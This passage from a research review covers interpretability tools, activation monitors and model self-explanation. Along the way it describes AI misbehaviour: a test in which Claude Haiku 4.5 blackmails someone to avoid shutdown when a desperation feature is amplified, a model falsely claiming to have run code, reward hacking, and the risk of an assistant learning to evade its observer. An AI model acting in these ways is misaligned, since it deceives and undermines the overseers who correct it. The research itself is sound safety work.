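One feature shows why both are needed. It is most active in passages about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that it promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A reader who saw only the passages might have called it a business feature and expected amplifying it to produce text about companies.

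Features that closely track the input and features that strongly affect the output may be largely different sets. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took the words that each feature's direction most favours and measured how often those words activate the feature and how much more likely they become when the feature is amplified. Features rarely scored high on both measures. The first score was high mainly in early layers and the second in late ones, while features in the middle layers scored low on both.

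In one example, a feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on a story, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a late-layer feature for "hair" produced a story about a girl whose hair was a mess, although "hair" was not among the words that activated the feature. Because both scores rely on the same list of favoured words, they could miss a feature that acts indirectly by activating other features.

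*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives a cleaner example of two features with similar descriptions. Both responded to passages about the colour green and promoted words for green. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, both were active on the same word. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

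The second feature's connections to later features, however, suggested that it deals with hex codes, the strings that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00, a green, to 0000FF, a blue. A feature's effect therefore depends on the prompt, so finding no effect on one prompt does not prove that the feature has no effect on others.

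Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when it also saw the feature's favoured words and connections to later features. The sample is small and the researchers present the work as preliminary, but the first score suggests that the passages contained little information about which feature mattered.

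Interventions have problems too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms". With the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unaltered model wrote about baseball. When the researchers set the feature to a moderate value, the model switched to soccer, and it wrote about tennis only when they doubled that value. If they had tried only one of these values, their conclusion about the feature would have depended on which one they chose. Very high values may also push the network into states that ordinary text never produces, as noise can in activation patching.

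### Testing tools against prompt edits

If a description of activity doesn't establish its effect, tools that describe activations might be of little use for predicting the effects of editing a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with edits that CHIVE had already run. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and one of CHIVE's claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour rate, then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

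One version of the predictor had only this information. Three others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study:

- An activation oracle is a language model that its developers have trained to answer ordinary questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One puts an activation into words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words, and developers train them together to make the rebuilt version match the original.
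- The sparse autoencoder gave the predictor the 15 most active features at each chosen position, together with their descriptions.

The researchers chose these tools because all three had helped in earlier tests. They also repeated the experiment with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B (guessing would score 0.5).

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
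|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B or with a reasoning model either. Varying the number of calls allowed from two to ten, or the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, made no significant difference for Opus. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

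The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer for 8% to 16% of the claims, depending on the tool, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The tool thus made the predictor more likely to predict no effect for both groups, without making it much better at telling them apart.

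For the randomNum script, for example, the natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor infer that the names mattered. In the chatbot case, the autoencoder's outputs contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly inferred that asking for replies in natural language would not change the recommendation of MiniLM.

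In the Twitch case, Gemma copied the channel name "xqc" from another tool's default setting, but the outputs mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default setting was irrelevant and lowered its probability that changing it would matter from 56% to 32%. Without these outputs, it had noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt. Since xqc is a famous streamer, the outputs may have accurately described what Gemma's activations contained, but they pointed to the wrong cause.

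In another case, a user wanted an introduction for a story titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma invented an actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity work from the introduction. The tool's output for "Crew" mentioned a 1960s television programme but nothing about giving, so the predictor again wrongly predicted that the edit would have no effect.

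### Why the tools did not help

Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The outputs almost always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could usually see in the conversation anyway. They explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). This rose to 1.2% when the researchers included the outputs for every word, not only the words the predictor had chosen. Opus 4.8 searched for these statements and the researchers checked the ones it flagged, so they could catch false alarms but not statements that Opus had missed.

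Weaker hints were more common. A judge found at least one output supporting the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. The frequency of these hints predicted whether an edit changed the behaviour with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the predictor that read only the conversation. Adding the hints to that predictor's estimates raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they contained almost no information beyond the text.

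The researchers offer three possible explanations. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would have to analyse the weights or the connections between components. Activations may contain the information but the tools may fail to extract it, and training the tools on CHIVE's data might then help. Or the predictors may need better instructions or support for using the tools' outputs. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, although the failed attempts to improve the instructions count somewhat against the last one.

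The same kinds of tools had been useful in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw or secret and measure how well investigators find it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that investigators given their tool did better than those without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

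Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviours are easier to detect because narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of its answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour like the randomNum mistake is an ordinary part of the prompt. The names max and min should be visible in the activations whether or not they cause the error, so finding them there does little to explain the error.

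The evaluation was limited to tools that read activations. It excluded activation patching and amplification, which change activations, because changing an activation would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how much higher than 0.81 the AUROC could have been.

Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Developers more often use these tools to study sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the activations might represent more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues still find the failure on simple behaviours discouraging, because a tool's answer is hardest to check in the cases where developers most want to use it.

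People often defend such tools as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a puzzling behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, at least 60% of attempts included the tool's explanation among the first three guesses, and in most cases all attempts did. Choosing the right hypothesis was harder than generating it in these cases, though four are too few to settle the matter.

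### Models with hidden rules

One method that works inside the network did help in a different test. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input listed ten facts, for instance about a car for sale, and each rule used one to four of them. In one example, a model decides to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

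Some of the copies explained their decisions with the real rule, some had no training in giving explanations, and some made the right decision but confidently cited facts that the rule did not use. An investigating agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to infer the rule. Another model then used the inferred rule to predict the decisions on 90 further inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

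| Information besides the ten decisions | Untrained explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Gradient attribution calculates how much a slight change in the numbers representing one fact would change the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Relevance patching modifies this calculation. When the model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked best. In the other two conditions, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and the other tools did not reliably help.

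The advantage was larger for identifying which facts a rule used. On a 100-point score that penalises both missing and wrongly named facts, relevance patching reached 78.4 for models without trained explanations, compared with 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. The agent sometimes identified the right facts but still made wrong predictions, because it also had to work out thresholds such as the risk score of 70.

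To find out why the methods differed, the researchers analysed the scores each gave to five facts about cars. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. For the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation into the words it makes more likely, this accounted for 2% of the variation, while 47% depended on which of the five facts was being scored. The logit lens mostly detected that the prompt mentioned a colour or a brand, rather than whether the decision depended on it, as relevance patching did.

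A gradient estimates how a small change to the input would change the output, so it is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a feature description. But it covers only small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, so it is unknown whether gradients would help with CHIVE's edits.

Pando also narrows down why tools succeed in auditing games. Its rules were implanted, yet sparse autoencoders did not help. The relevant and irrelevant facts appear together in every prompt, so no out-of-place concept reveals the rule. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' suggestion that the tools' earlier successes depended on such concepts.

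But the gains from gradients were modest. A simple program listed rules of the right form and kept those consistent with the ten decisions. Without using the network's internals, it scored 77.1% for models without trained explanations and 78.5% for models with misleading ones, close to the scores of the gradient-based methods. The program had the advantage of being given the form of the rules, but its success suggests that the agent had not extracted everything it could from the decisions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also had an AI agent try 78 ways to improve on these methods, and the best raised accuracy by only another 1 to 2 points.

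### Monitoring and investigation

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives two main uses for this research. One is monitoring, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading their output. The other is investigating incidents to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation drove its decision. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

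CHIVE's results matter less for monitoring than for investigation. A monitor can be useful if, for example, signs of concealment appear in the activations more often when a model is hiding something, even if nobody knows what caused the behaviour. Developers can measure its misses and false alarms on known cases. An investigator who asks which part of a situation drove a decision wants a counterfactual explanation, and the tools gave no advantage over reading the conversation for that task. Karvonen and colleagues add that most published case studies do not compare a tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much the tool contributed.

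Investigators can change activations as well as read them. Goel and colleagues studied a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can avoid being shut down by blackmailing the person responsible, which it normally refuses to do. They found several features with similar descriptions related to desperation and amplified each one. Only one led the model to blackmail, and it was the only one whose connections to later features suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. This shows that amplifying the feature can produce blackmail. To find out whether the feature was responsible in a real incident, an investigator would have to rerun the incident with it suppressed and see whether the behaviour became less common.

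## How well models explain themselves in each form

Most users who want to know why a model gave an answer ask the model. The reply is a self-explanation, which can be counterfactual ("I would have recommended surgery for a younger patient") or describe a property ("I tend to recommend cautious treatments"). Researchers can test either kind the same way they test explanations from other sources, whether or not the model drew on its internal state to write it.

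### Asking what would have changed the answer

Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have to be different for it to predict a low risk. The model answers that a pressure of 110 would be enough. The doctor can describe the same man with that pressure in a new conversation and see whether the model predicts a low risk. Without this check, the doctor might choose a treatment based on a false explanation.

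In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models. Using simplified data on income, house prices and heart disease, they asked for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. Each dataset contained every combination of values for its two to four features, giving 1,600 to 1,936 cases. The models made a prediction for every case, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

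They then asked each model to revise a case so that the model would make the opposite prediction. A revision is valid if the model makes the opposite prediction when it sees the revised case in a new conversation. On the income data, 97% of revisions were valid on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest revision that would work, only 36% were valid.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the revisions were far larger than necessary. Let d be the distance between two cases, on a scale where 1 separates the opposite extremes of the dataset. If x is the original case, x′ the model's revision and x* the nearest case with the opposite prediction, then:

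excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Every revision by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was valid, but its average excess distance was 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to revise a house so that its own price prediction would be above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone who knows that larger houses cost more could have given that answer without knowing anything about o3.

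When the researchers asked for the smallest change, o3's valid revisions had an average excess distance of no more than 0.02, but only about 40% of its revisions were valid. Across all models and datasets, the share of revisions that exactly matched a smallest possible one rose from 3% to 15%. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset, and more capable models were not consistently better.

Unstable predictions near the boundary explain few of the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its invalid revisions remained invalid under all 50 wordings. The models' written reasoning may better explain the failures, since it contained no attempts to predict how the model would respond to the revised case. However, asking the models for such predictions made little difference.

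The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The result is compatible with the finding in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that explanations help observers predict a model's answers, because an explanation can identify the right features and still be wrong about how much they would have to change to alter the answer.

### Asking about traits

Untrained models had trouble with counterfactuals, but some fine-tuned models can describe their general tendencies well. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two economic options. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models afterwards described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

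Betley and colleagues also gave some models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state the trigger, which would have been the counterfactual explanation.

Results from questionnaires are less encouraging. In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks, and found that the traits models reported did not reliably predict what they did. Instructing a model to adopt a persona changed its questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour. Contreras also found a gap between self-reports and behaviour in the study of 25 models.

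Betley and colleagues trained a strong, narrow tendency into a model and then asked the model about it. Personality questionnaires instead cover broad traits, such as agreeableness, without specifying a reference distribution, and a model can answer them by repeating how assistants usually describe themselves. The persona experiment shows that a model's self-description can change while its behaviour stays the same. A self-reported trait is therefore a hypothesis to test against the model's outputs, even if the model sounds certain.

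### Training a model to describe its own workings

Ordinary training rewards accurate statements about the world and useful answers, so it does little to teach models about themselves. Li and colleagues therefore trained models directly on explanations of what happens inside a network. They kept one copy of a model unchanged as the target and fine-tuned another model, the explainer, to answer questions about it. When they say Qwen3-8B explains itself, they mean that a fine-tuned copy explains the original.

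One task was to write feature descriptions, which are property explanations. The researchers took a direction from the activations of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, inserted it into the explainer's input in place of a word, and asked what kind of text activates it. A judge compared each answer with the published description and scored it from 0 to 100. The trained Llama explainer scored 76.2 on features it had not seen in training, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 with the same training. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and Llama without this training scored 40.1, even when only the best of its five attempts was counted.

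Some of the trained explainer's apparent mistakes were errors in the published descriptions. For instance, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its published description mentions technical terms about computation, but the explainer correctly described phrases that express contrast. Llama needed less training data than Qwen. With under 1% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

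The other two tasks produced counterfactual explanations. In the patching task, the explainer received a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", a list of possible answers, and an activation from a run on a similar prompt. It had to predict what the target would answer with that activation patched in. In the hint task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict the target's answer without the hint. Both datasets balanced cases in which the answer changed with cases in which it did not.

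The table gives the percentage of exact matches, which required the explainer to predict both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
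| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a far larger difference than the choice of explainer. Even a model other than the one being explained learned to predict more than 40% of the outcomes exactly, while the untrained models almost always failed. But each task is narrow because it uses only one kind of edit. A model that learns how hints affect Qwen's answers to exam questions may learn nothing about why Qwen misreads a function.

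### Training on edits to real prompts

Strong results with hints may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on the varied edits that CHIVE had tested, citing work by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts in which a training method gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

Each training example contains a prompt, the model's own answer and a question about an edit. For the randomNum script, the question is whether the model's description of the range would change if the parameters were renamed a and b. The model must answer "Yes" or "No", and the measured behaviour rates determine which is correct. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such questions from investigations by Claude Opus. A small model might improve only because it is learning from a stronger one, so they also had Qwen3.5-397B investigate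 itself and trained it on 40,368 questions.

Training made both models much better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations they had not seen. They also improved on prompts from PETRI, an automated tool for provoking risky behaviour that supplied none of the training data. On every set of questions, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside observer that read the same conversations. Coming this close is a real achievement for Qwen3-8B, which is far smaller than Opus, but a developer with access to Opus gains little accuracy from asking the trained model instead.

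The training also helped models recognise when hints had changed their answers, although it did not target this. In one test, a user described a personal conflict, asked who was in the wrong and stated an opinion. In the other, an exam question came with a cue, such as a professor's supposed view or a check mark beside one option. Each model was then asked whether its answer would have been different without the opinion or cue. The table shows how often each model answered "yes", which would ideally be 100% when the opinion or cue had changed the answer and 0% when it had not.

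| Model answering | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion had no effect | Cue changed the answer | Cue had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

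The untrained models mostly gave the same answer regardless of the case. After training, Qwen3-8B distinguished the cases well for opinions, but it still said the cue had mattered in about half of the exam questions where it had not. The larger model still tended to answer "no". However, it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the opinion or cue had mattered, so its AUROC was better than its answers alone would suggest.

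Yes-or-no questions are limited because someone has to think of the edit first. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained models to give open-ended explanations. For example, a model asked why it had described the range wrongly had to name the causes and the edits that support them. The training targets were CHIVE's written reports, rephrased in the first person. These reports are less reliable than the rates CHIVE measures.

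The results were weaker. In the tests with opinions and cues, a judge checked whether each explanation named the opinion or cue as a cause only when it had changed the answer. Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus, but did not improve Qwen3-8B's. On CHIVE's own investigations, five other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, and a strong predictor did better by reading the conversation alone. These explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of the claims were false.

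This contrasts with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which explanations from ordinary models generally helped. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Those explanations were mostly about classifications of short, structured records with few features to choose from, while CHIVE's prompts are often long and contain many plausible causes. It is also easier to recognise whether a proposed edit matters than to find the edit that matters without help.

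### Explanations of a model that is changing

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. The correct explanations used in training describe the model as it was beforehand, so even a model that learns them perfectly might describe how it used to behave.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on explanations of its original behaviour can still correctly explain its behaviour after training changes it. Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answers A with a hint and B without it. It is trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If the model answers B in both cases after training, that explanation is now false. The trained model often contradicts it and correctly says that removing the hint would not change its answer.

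The researchers tested this on exam questions with hints, moral judgements about personal stories, and requests that a model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. When the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the exam questions, 82% on the moral judgements and 63% on the requests. Its training had included no explanations based on that behaviour.

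The effect depended on limiting how much the model changed. The training minimised this sum:

explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

The parameter λ sets how heavily training penalises a model for departing from its original answers. With a λ of about 0.005 or more, explanations of exam answers followed the model's current behaviour. With no penalty, the model changed much more, and its explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its current one.

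Guo and colleagues suspect that a model learns to connect its explanations to its behaviour only if most of the training explanations are true of it at the time. They tested this by continually updating the explanations so that a fixed share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were randomly wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% were correct and disappeared at 60% or below. However, it also appeared when the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The share of correct explanations therefore can't fully account for the effect, and the researchers found further evidence against this account when they varied the speed of training.

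The model could also explain behaviour that it learned separately from its training in explanation. The researchers trained a model to answer nonsense questions, to which it could not already have learned answers, while teaching it to explain its answers only on real exam questions. It correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions used in training and 79.8% of its answers to new ones. A version that had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted these answers only at chance level.

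Guo and colleagues used activation patching, copying activations between runs at many layers and positions, and measured the effect on both the model's answer and its explanation. Patches that strongly affected one tended to affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 for a model trained without it. The model trained with the penalty thus seems to reuse much of the computation behind its answer when it explains that answer.

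If this extends to other tasks, developers could teach a model once to explain itself, then continue training it without collecting new explanations. So far, each model has learned and explained only one narrow kind of edit. The method also needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses every harmful request whatever the user's role, the correct explanation is always that nothing would change, and the model can learn to repeat that sentence.

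### An observer that shares the model's weights

A model may not admit what it did, which gives a developer who wants to catch misbehaviour another reason to doubt its self-explanations. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user questioned it. The researchers therefore gave the model a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The two roles share weights, but the observer's training rewards only accuracy, and the assistant never sees the observer's reports.

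The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the observer learns from equal numbers of two kinds of example:

- In behaviour prediction, the observer sees a prompt and predicts something about the answer, such as how it will begin. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the correct prediction after reading five of the assistant's answers, and it must fit at least four of them.
- In hidden-trait examples, the assistant receives an instruction to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate or a disappointed museum guide. The observer sees the response without the instruction and answers a question about it, such as whether it did what the user asked.

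Both kinds are closer to property explanations than to counterfactual ones. A prediction that fits several sampled answers describes what they have in common, but only for one prompt. The hidden-trait questions are about qualities of a single response, and the observer does not have to name the trait.

Prompt edits first appear in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where the observer reasons before answering and is rewarded for accuracy. It is given a conversation, a behaviour with its original rate, and an edit from a CHIVE investigation, and it predicts the new rate. If it predicts p and the measured rate is y, its reward is 1 − (p − y)². For example, a prediction of 30% when the measured rate is 20% gets a reward of 0.99. This stage uses 4,520 such questions, along with multiple-choice questions about how the assistant's answer would differ from those of other models. For most of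 the training, the researchers also train the assistant to keep answering as it did originally.

They tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that were not part of its training:

| Behaviour | Question for the observer | Observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Would the verdict change without the user's opinion? | 0.863 |
| Value leakage | Would an estimate shift if a donation depended on it? | 0.890 |
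| Lying under pressure | Did the assistant give the answer it believed? | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | Is this action an attempt to cheat on a coding task? | 0.985 |
| False claims | Did the assistant lie about running code or being human? | 0.984 |

In the value-leakage test, for example, the assistant estimates the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user might then add that an estimate above some threshold would send money to a bad cause. The donation doesn't affect the number of spots, but the assistant's estimates fall. The observer has to predict these shifts.

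The observer's mean AUROC over the five tests was 0.907 when it answered without reasoning. The comparison methods did worse:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside monitor (GLM-5.3) reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
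| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer's largest advantages were on sycophancy and value leakage, the two tests with counterfactual questions. The outside monitor scored 0.995 on false claims, slightly above the observer, but only 0.697 on a sample of the sycophancy cases. Unlike a false claim to be human, sycophancy often isn't visible in the conversation.

Observers trained only on behaviour prediction reached a mean AUROC of 0.878, and those trained only on hidden traits reached 0.890. An equal mixture reached 0.904 in one comparison and 0.907 in another, so the two kinds of supervised data complement each other, though the gain from combining them is small. The score of 0.907 does not depend on the prompt edits, because supervised training alone reached it.

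It is harder to tell how much the prompt edits contributed. When the observer reasoned before answering, its mean AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.823 after reinforcement learning, about the same as the outside monitor's 0.822 with reasoning. However, this stage combined prompt edits with multiple-choice questions, and no experiment separated them. The reasoning observer also still did worse than the one that answered immediately. The researchers suspect that the answer format is the main reason, because a stated probability such as 20% is coarser than the probabilities the network computes for each answer.

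Training the observer unexpectedly affected the assistant. When the researchers repeated the tests on the retrained assistant's own responses, every comparison method improved on average, and the score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The assistant may have learned to report on itself, or its activations or behaviour may have become easier to interpret. The researchers warn against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

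The evidence comes from one model, and the test of reward hacking contained only 40 cases. The questions also had a fixed set of answers, so the results do not show whether the observer could explain a behaviour in its own words, the task on which CHIVE's trained models did poorly.

### The dispute over privileged access

A model could learn to predict its own behaviour as an outsider would, by studying many examples. It has privileged access if it can also use information about itself that an outsider with the same examples lacks. Researchers usually test for this by training the model being explained (the target) and a second model on the same data about the target. If the target then explains its own behaviour better than the second model does, they count this as evidence of privileged access.

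By this test, Li and colleagues found privileged access in all three of their tasks. However, the advantage may come from being similar to the target model rather than from being the same model. Llama-3-8B, a closely related earlier model, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Explainers generally did better when their activations resembled the target's. Qwen's activations were almost entirely unlike Llama's, so Qwen can make little use of a direction from Llama's activations until it is trained to translate it.

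In the patching task, Qwen scored 64.0% when it had the copied activation and 59.9% when the researchers withheld it. Llama scored 54.1% with the activation. Most of Qwen's advantage therefore seems to come from knowing how Qwen responds to such prompts. Similarly, Qwen can predict what it would answer without a hint by working out the exam question again, and it will probably repeat its own mistakes, whereas Llama would make different ones. An outsider lacks this information, but a model can use it without inspecting the process that produced its earlier answer.

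Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in explaining themselves with nearly the same pair, Qwen3-8B and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and on the same number about the other. For both targets, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the target did. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, which fits an earlier study by Felix Binder and colleagues that found none with hints. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can use any privileged access. Learning this takes little data when every edit removes a hint, but may take far more than 23,944 examples when the edits are as varied as CHIVE's.

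The form of the question could also contribute. CHIVE asks only whether an edit matters, while an exact match on Li and colleagues' hint data also requires giving the new answer. When only the yes-or-no part is scored, on a 100-point scale, Llama's advantage in explaining itself shrinks to 2.4 points for patching and 2.9 for hints. CHIVE's test used about 1,400 to 1,500 claims per target, so it could easily have missed a gap that small. But Qwen's advantage with hints remains large (87.0 against 70.5), so the form of the question cannot be the full explanation.

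A more important difference may be the length of the behaviour. An exam answer is a single letter, which a network can recompute in one step. To predict in the same way whether it would misstate the range of randomNum, Qwen would have to write a long explanation of the edited script, but CHIVE's format requires an immediate "Yes" or "No". This account would also fit Guo and colleagues' results, in which the effect was weakest for refusals, their only task with freely written responses. Nobody has tested it directly.

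Guo and colleagues see their results as evidence for a possibly stronger form of privileged access, because the model explained changes in its behaviour that were absent from its training explanations. As a check, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. Both models started from the same weights, so the gap is hard to attribute to a difference in general ability. But this comparison, too, used exam questions with hints.

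The gap was much larger in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. Two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, were trained on the observer's supervised data and reached mean AUROCs of 0.684 and 0.647, against 0.907 for the observer. The researchers conclude that access to the assistant's internal state probably helps. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the outside monitor scored 0.828 without this training. On false claims, which the monitor detected almost perfectly from the text, neither trained model exceeded 0.63. Something other than a lack of privileged access must have limited their scores, perhaps a failure to learn the observer's role.

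Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models predict many aspects of their own behaviour better than other models do, despite the null result with hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that a model's own explanations help predictors more than other models' explanations do. But a 2026 study by Siqi Zeng and colleagues did not always find such an advantage after training. The observer study does not resolve whether models have this advantage on CHIVE's varied edits. Its outsiders received only the supervised training, so it never compared them with the observer after both had practised predicting the effects of prompt edits.
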